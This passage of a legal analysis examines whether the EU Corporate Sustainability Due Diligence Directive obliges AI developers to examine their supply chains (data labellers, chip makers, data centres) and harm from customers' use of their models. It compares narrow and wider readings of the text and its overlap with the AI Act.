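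Rules for "specific products, services or situations" are safer because the amended Article 4 explicitly allows them. The 2026 recitals cite emerging risks as a reason for allowing them. A country could probably require sellers of facial recognition or hiring software to check their customers, but probably couldn't impose the same duty on the whole AI industry.

### An AI developer's suppliers

*Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025), a student note in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*, is the most detailed study of how the upstream half applies to AI. Johnston divides the supply chain into hardware (chips, servers and data centres) and software (from collecting data to training and adjusting the model). He concludes that the Directive covers both, because the definition includes "extraction", the "provision of services" and the development of the service.

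Johnston analysed the 2024 version, which had lower thresholds, so his account of which companies have duties is out of date. His reading of the definition still applies because its wording has not changed.

**Data labellers and content moderators.** A contractor whose staff label training data contributes to the development of the product, so it is clearly upstream. So are moderators who remove violent or abusive text before training. Johnston cites reports from 2023 that OpenAI used low-paid workers in Kenya to process such text for ChatGPT. Developers also find labellers through online platforms that treat them as freelancers. Freelance status doesn't put the work outside the Directive, whose annex protects an adequate living income for self-employed workers as well as a living wage for employees.

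How far the data supply chain extends is less clear. A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer is a direct partner. If the developer copies a website's text without asking, the site's operator has no agreement with the developer and would be an indirect partner only if running the site counts as business "related to" the developer's product, which seems a strained reading. The copying itself is part of the developer's own operations.

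The definition covers chip makers and their mineral suppliers, naming each stage from the extraction of raw materials to the manufacture of parts. Johnston notes how concentrated the chip industry is, with Nvidia a leading designer, the Taiwanese company TSMC making many of the chips, and the Dutch company ASML building the machines that print them. In practice, few developers can put much pressure on suppliers like these, and they have even less influence over a cobalt or rare earth mine several steps further up the supply chain.

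A developer can use independent reports and industry schemes instead of inspecting mines itself. If severe harm continued after all other measures had failed, the rules on suspending a business relationship would in principle apply even to a supplier the developer depends on. An authority seems very unlikely to order a developer to stop buying chips, and the developer could argue that suspension would do more harm than good.

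**Data-centre operators.** A company that runs servers for a developer is upstream, since the developer could not provide its service without them. If OpenAI leases a data centre from Microsoft, the maker of the chips inside is an indirect partner of OpenAI as well as a supplier to Microsoft, because its work relates to OpenAI's service whoever owns the building. Both companies would have the duty to examine labour abuses behind the chips, and they could share the information. The Directive is clearer on this than Johnston suggests. He concludes that OpenAI presumably should examine such abuses, but finds the wording of such laws too vague.

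Data centres can also harm the people who live near them. Johnston cites an estimate that even a small one-megawatt site may use 26 million litres of water a year. Water use counts as an adverse impact under the annex only if it has serious effects, such as denying someone access to safe drinking water, so where a site is located matters more than how much water it uses.

Johnston also looked at what developers already do. Microsoft and Google published annual reports on their supply chains. OpenAI had a code of conduct for suppliers but no meaningful data on whether suppliers followed it, and he could not readily find a code at Anthropic. He describes OpenAI and Anthropic as falling short of their "pending" obligations. This is a fair warning about how much they had left to do, but neither company was breaking the Directive because its duties had not begun.

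An AI developer can also be a business partner under the definition, because it supplies other companies. Johnston argues that a covered company that uses AI to design, sell or deliver its products must examine the AI developer's supply chain. The argument is convincing for Volkswagen, which has built ChatGPT into its cars, but less so for a company whose staff use a chatbot to write emails. Large customers could therefore ask a developer below the thresholds, such as Mistral, about its data labellers, even though the developer has no duties of its own.

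### Cloud platforms and business customers

A cloud platform can be both upstream and downstream of an AI developer. It is upstream when it rents out the servers on which the developer trains a model. It may also be a downstream distributor when it offers the finished model to its own customers, but only if the arrangement meets all the conditions.

Two of them are doubtful. The platform may be reselling a service rather than a product, in which case recital 26 excludes it. It may also be acting for itself, like the independent shop, if it sets its own prices and signs its own contracts. A platform that sells the model on commission as the developer's agent is more likely to count.

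If the platform does count, the developer must check its distribution work, which could include a decision to supply the model to a government known for persecuting its critics. This doesn't mean the developer must also check what the government does with the model afterwards, because that is use rather than distribution.

A business customer that builds on the model is outside the chain. The recruitment firm filters applications for its own purposes and does not distribute, transport or store anything for the developer. A software company that puts the model inside an app and sells the app under its own name is also outside the chain, because the app it distributes is its own product and it sells the app for itself.

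If the recruitment firm is above the size thresholds, it must itself look for discrimination, because the filtering is part of its own operations. Most such firms are far too small. In that case, nobody has a duty under the Directive to look for the harm, unless the developer's model design choices count as part of its own operations.

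## Whether harm from the use of an AI product is covered

The recruitment firm's filter is outside the developer's chain of activities, so the developer doesn't have to check how the firm runs it. But Article 8 also requires companies to look for harm "arising from their own operations", and a developer designs its model, decides how to test it and chooses whom to sell it to. If the filter rejects applicants from one ethnic group because of a bias that the model picked up in training, the harm began with the developer, even though it happens at the recruitment firm.

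On a narrow reading of the Directive, an AI developer has no duty regarding harm from customers' use of its product, because the legislators deliberately removed such use from the Directive's scope. On a wider reading, the developer must look for harm that its own design and sales decisions help to cause, even if that harm occurs only when a customer uses the product.

### The narrow reading

The Commission's 2022 proposal covered the use of products, but the governments removed that coverage. Removing it achieved very little if "own operations" already covered all harm from use. The legislators also had a model for a broader rule. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* points out that the OECD's 2023 guidelines recommend due diligence on those who "receive, license, buy or use products or services", including foreseeable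 misuse. The Directive came a year later and contains nothing similar.

In 2026, the German chemical industry association, VCI, asked the Commission to confirm the narrow reading. Chemicals, like AI models, have many uses that their makers don't control. VCI's *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026) argues that harm caused by actors beyond the chain is out of scope, and that making and selling a product should "therefore" not count as causing that harm.

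A company has no duty to check on actors beyond its chain of activities, but that alone does not show that harm from the use of its product is excluded. The definition of the chain concerns only what business partners do and doesn't determine what counts as the company's own conduct. If a car maker fits bad brakes, the crash happens while a customer is driving, but fitting the brakes was still the car maker's own conduct.

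Van den Berghe and colleagues, who campaign for a broader law, partly agree with VCI's reading of the text. They treat harm from use as a gap in the downstream definition and urge governments to simplify that definition when they transpose the Directive.

### The wider reading

The wider reading starts from the wording of Article 8. The phrase "where related to their chains of activities" limits only the duty to examine business partners. A company must examine its own operations whether or not they relate to its chain of activities.

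Articles 10 and 11 require a company, where relevant, to change its strategy and operations, "including purchasing practices, design and distribution practices". The word "design" is by itself only weak evidence that the directive covers products that harm their users. It seems to fit such products, but design decisions can also harm the workers who make a product. For example, a fashion company that changes a design at the last minute can force a factory's staff into overtime. BusinessEurope's *A reduction program with a clear target* (2026), a paper from the European employers' federation, lists fewer late changes to specifications among good purchasing practices.

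The definition of stakeholders is better evidence that such harm is covered. It includes people "directly affected by the products, services and operations of the company", and it would be odd to require a company to consult people about harm it is free to ignore. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition by adding "directly" and removing the explicit mention of consumers, but kept the reference to products and services.

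Another argument rests on Article 10, which distinguishes harm that a business partner causes alone from harm that the company and a partner cause jointly. The article specifies a partner "in the chain of activities" only for harm that the partner causes alone. Discrimination that results from both the model's bias and the recruitment firm's carelessness could therefore count as joint harm, even though the firm is a business partner outside the chain. This argument isn't sufficient by itself, because Article 10 applies only to harm that the company identified, or should have identified, under Article 8.

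The clearest support for the wider reading, that harm from use is covered, is in the FAQ on the Directive that the European Commission published in July 2024. In section 5.3, on the impacts of products and services "through their use", the Commission states that companies must identify the impacts linked to their own operations and make the necessary changes, including to "the design of products/services". The Directive itself mentions only "design", so the Commission has chosen the meaning that supports this reading.

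The FAQ is not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. It also predates the 2026 amendment, and its answers on company size and civil liability are out of date. But the amendment didn't change the wording of Article 8(1) or the passage on design, so this answer is as reliable as it was in 2024.

BSR, a sustainability consultancy and business network, applied the FAQ to technology companies while Omnibus I was still a proposal. It concluded that the Directive covers how developers design AI systems to deal with biased results and breaches of privacy, as well as the sale of surveillance software to buyers likely to use it for persecution. BSR relies on the FAQ, so its view adds little independent support. Filodiritto's *Compliance through Assessing Fundamental Rights*, a legal commentary, also concludes that AI companies must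 protect rights that the use of AI could impair, but does not explain how this fits with the limits on the chain of activities.

### A duty to design and sell with care

A middle position fits the text better than the narrowest or the widest reading. Under it, a developer must design and sell with care but doesn't have to police its customers. The narrowest reading would let a developer ignore a flaw it built itself. The widest would make it responsible for everything its customers do, which the legislators rejected.

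Because hiring is an obvious use for a language model, the developer in the recruitment example would test whether its model ranks equally qualified applicants differently by ethnic group, reduce any bias it finds and warn customers about what remains. It would not have to inspect the firm's filter or ask for the firm's hiring statistics. If complaints from several customers' applicants pointed to the same bias, the developer would have to examine the model again.

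Selling with care is hard to separate clearly from policing customers, because a careful seller needs to know something about the buyer. The Directive's risk-based method helps, because a company only has to look closely at the areas of greatest risk. It would need to check an interior ministry ordering facial recognition, but not a bakery subscribing to a chatbot.

Models that run on the developer's own servers raise a further problem, because the developer keeps serving the customer after the sale. If the developer already has evidence of abuse, cutting the customer off is a decision about its own service. It is much less clear whether the developer must search customers' activity for such evidence. A rule based on what the developer knows would give developers a reason to monitor less.

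The middle position is the most convincing of the three, but a court could still reject it because the Directive does not define "own operations" and its history supports the narrow reading.

### Which harms count

On any reading, a developer only has to look for the kinds of harm that the Directive recognises. Several rights in the annex of the European Union's consolidated text fit AI well:

- the right to life, which a model could threaten by encouraging suicide or helping someone to build a weapon;
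- protection from unlawful interference with privacy and attacks on reputation, which could cover surveillance and faked sexual images;
- children's right to health and their protection from sexual exploitation;
- equal treatment in employment.

The directive's annex lists discrimination only in employment. It therefore covers a recruitment filter that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, but not a model that refuses loans for the same reason. The annex doesn't list freedom of expression.

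A right missing from the annex's list can still count if it appears in one of the treaties that the annex names: the two main UN human rights covenants, the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the core conventions of the International Labour Organization. Three conditions apply:

- a company must be able to abuse the right;
- the abuse must directly impair an interest that the treaties protect;
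- the company must have been able to reasonably foresee the risk, given its business, its sector and where it operates.

The loan model would probably pass, because the covenant on civil and political rights contains a general ban on discrimination, lenders can plainly discriminate, and bias in automated lending is a well-known risk. The developer's best objection would be that the covenant is addressed to states. It is harder to argue that fraud is covered, because neither covenant contains a general right to property. A developer might therefore have no duty to look for scams that cost people their savings, even if criminals used its model for thousands of such scams.

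Campaigners and industry disagree about how much of this to specify. The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) asks for official examples on freedom of expression and the right to information in its *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) Guidelines* (2026). VCI opposes any expansion of the annex and argues that states are better placed than companies to deal with many of its concepts.

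### Five cases

The table covers only developers above the size thresholds and harms that the Directive recognises. It uses the moderate form of the wider reading, which is a duty to design and sell with care.

| Case | Narrow reading | Wider reading |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot encourages a child to self-harm | Probably covered, because the developer provides the service itself | Covered |
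| An employer builds a biased hiring tool on the model | Outside | The developer must look for bias in the model, but need not inspect the tool |
| A cloud reseller supplies the model to an abusive buyer | Covers the reseller's distribution only if the reseller is in the chain | Also covers the developer's choice of reseller and resale terms |
| A government uses an export-controlled system for surveillance | Outside | Covers the developer's decision to build and sell the system |
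| Someone modifies downloaded weights and misuses them | Outside | Covers the decision to release the weights and the testing before it |

The chatbot is the easiest case, because no customer stands between the developer and the child. Providing the chatbot is the company's operation, even if the child was using a product. Similarly, a hospital that injures a patient can hardly excuse itself by saying that the patient was using its services.

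The developer's part in a hiring tool's bias depends largely on where the bias comes from. If the model scores applicants with certain names lower, the developer's training is at fault. If the employer tells the model to reject applicants from an ethnic group, the developer's part is smaller, though the developer still decides whether its model should follow such an instruction.

The developer could use its contract with a reseller to forbid sales to certain buyers. On the wider reading, this is a change to the developer's own distribution practices, so the directive could require it even if the reseller is outside the chain of activities.

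The export exclusion appears only in the definition of downstream partners' activities, so it doesn't cover a developer's own sale of the surveillance system. An export licence would help the developer show that it had acted reasonably, but wouldn't prove it, because a government may have approved the sale for diplomatic reasons.

Because the developer can't recall downloaded copies of a model's weights, nearly all of its duty would apply before release. Users can often remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, so a careful developer would test what the model can do without those safeguards.

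### Product or service?

The downstream part of the chain of activities covers distribution only if what is distributed is a "product", a word the Directive doesn't define. Downloaded weights look like a product, because the user receives and keeps a copy. A hosted model looks more like a service, because the customer pays for access while the developer runs the model and can change it at any time.

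The safer reading is that a hosted model is a service. One could argue that it is a product, because the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product even when customers only reach it over the internet. But that definition was written for claims about defective products, and the recital that excludes downstream services would have little effect on software companies if every online service counted as a product.

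Whether an AI model is classed as a product or a service matters less for the developer's own operations, which can include both. A hosted model may have no downstream distributors within the chain of activities, but its developer does far more of the work itself. The argument that harm from a model's use falls under the developer's own operations is therefore strongest for hosted models, which the chain covers least.

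### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Two other EU laws already require some companies to look for harm from the use of AI. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess every year how their services could harm fundamental rights.

Under Article 1(3), another EU law takes precedence over the Directive only if it pursues the same objectives, imposes more extensive or more specific obligations, and conflicts with the Directive. Even then, it prevails only to the extent of the conflict. Two laws that require similar assessments don't conflict, since a company can carry out both assessments.

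*The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, an analysis by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), expects that companies may argue that complying with the AI Act's rules on risk management and transparency also satisfies the Directive. BIICL asks whether that would be enough if a high-risk hiring system harmed workers, and calls on the Commission to clarify. The text suggests that it would not be enough, although a company could reuse much of its AI Act compliance work.

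BIICL points out that the Directive requires companies to engage with workers and their representatives, while the AI Act doesn't require this of providers of high-risk systems. BIICL suggests that the Directive should arguably prevail, but neither law needs to prevail over the other. The Directive's duty applies because the AI Act doesn't address this engagement.

The AI Act also covers some companies that the Directive doesn't, because its main obligations don't depend on turnover. Whoever sells the hiring tool has duties as its provider, and the recruitment firm has duties as its user. Some users, mainly public bodies, providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. A private recruitment firm would usually be exempt from this assessment.

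Developers of general-purpose models have had obligations under the AI Act since August 2025. For the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm, these include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights. The wider reading would therefore add less work for the largest developers than it first appears. It would add the most outside Europe, because the AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there, while the Directive protects people anywhere. If a developer sold a surveillance model to a government in Africa for use there, the Directive might be the only one of the three laws to apply.

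Where the two laws overlap, a company could be fined under both for the same conduct. Filodiritto warns that this could breach the principle that nobody should be punished twice for one offence. BusinessEurope wants the Commission to rule out parallel penalties and explain which law takes precedence.

### What could settle the question before a court does

The Commission must issue guidelines by 26 July 2027 on how to carry out due diligence and on risk factors, including those of products and services. It plans to adopt a set of guidelines in the first quarter of 2027, according to Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026). The Directive also requires sector-specific guidance but sets no deadline for it, so developers may have to begin complying in 2029 without official guidance on AI.

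National Law Review's *European Commission Opens Consultation on CS3D Implementation Guidelines* notes that the guidelines will not create enforceable duties of their own. They could still matter a great deal, because national authorities will probably follow them until a court disagrees. If the Commission repeats its FAQ answer on use in the guidelines, a developer that ignores design flaws will be taking a real risk. If it leaves the answer out, industry lawyers will take this to mean that the Commission has backed away from it.

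The public consultation ran from 12 June to 14 August 2026, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU/Global* (2026). The Commission asked mainly about suppliers, and VCI raised product use in an answer about how to find indirect business partners.

BusinessEurope asked for guidelines that don't extend the Directive's "practical reach" or create a presumption that a company which departs from them has broken the law. It wants the Commission to gain experience with the general guidelines before considering sector-specific guidance. Waiting is reasonable for industries with decades of practice in checking suppliers, but AI developers need general advice on supply chains less than they need to know whether the Directive covers harm from the use of their products.

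Campaigners, by contrast, wanted a wider reading. FIDH wants company policies to account for the risks of products and services, including those linked to particular countries and clients, regardless of how much the business is worth. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB, 2026) wants the guidelines anchored to the UN Guiding Principles, which would favour the wider reading because those principles cover harm from use. Human Rights Watch announced its own submission, filed on 23 July, in *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026).

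National laws could also settle the question within individual countries. Since Article 4(2) allows rules for specific products, a government could require developers of hiring or surveillance systems to test for foreseeable harm from their use. It could also try to define "own operations" to include design and sales decisions. That would be riskier because it could amount to rewriting Article 8, but the government could argue that it was only explaining a term the Directive leaves open.

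Most governments will probably copy the phrase, which would leave their courts with the same ambiguity. Ireland's choice may matter most for the big American developers, if Irish authorities end up supervising them.
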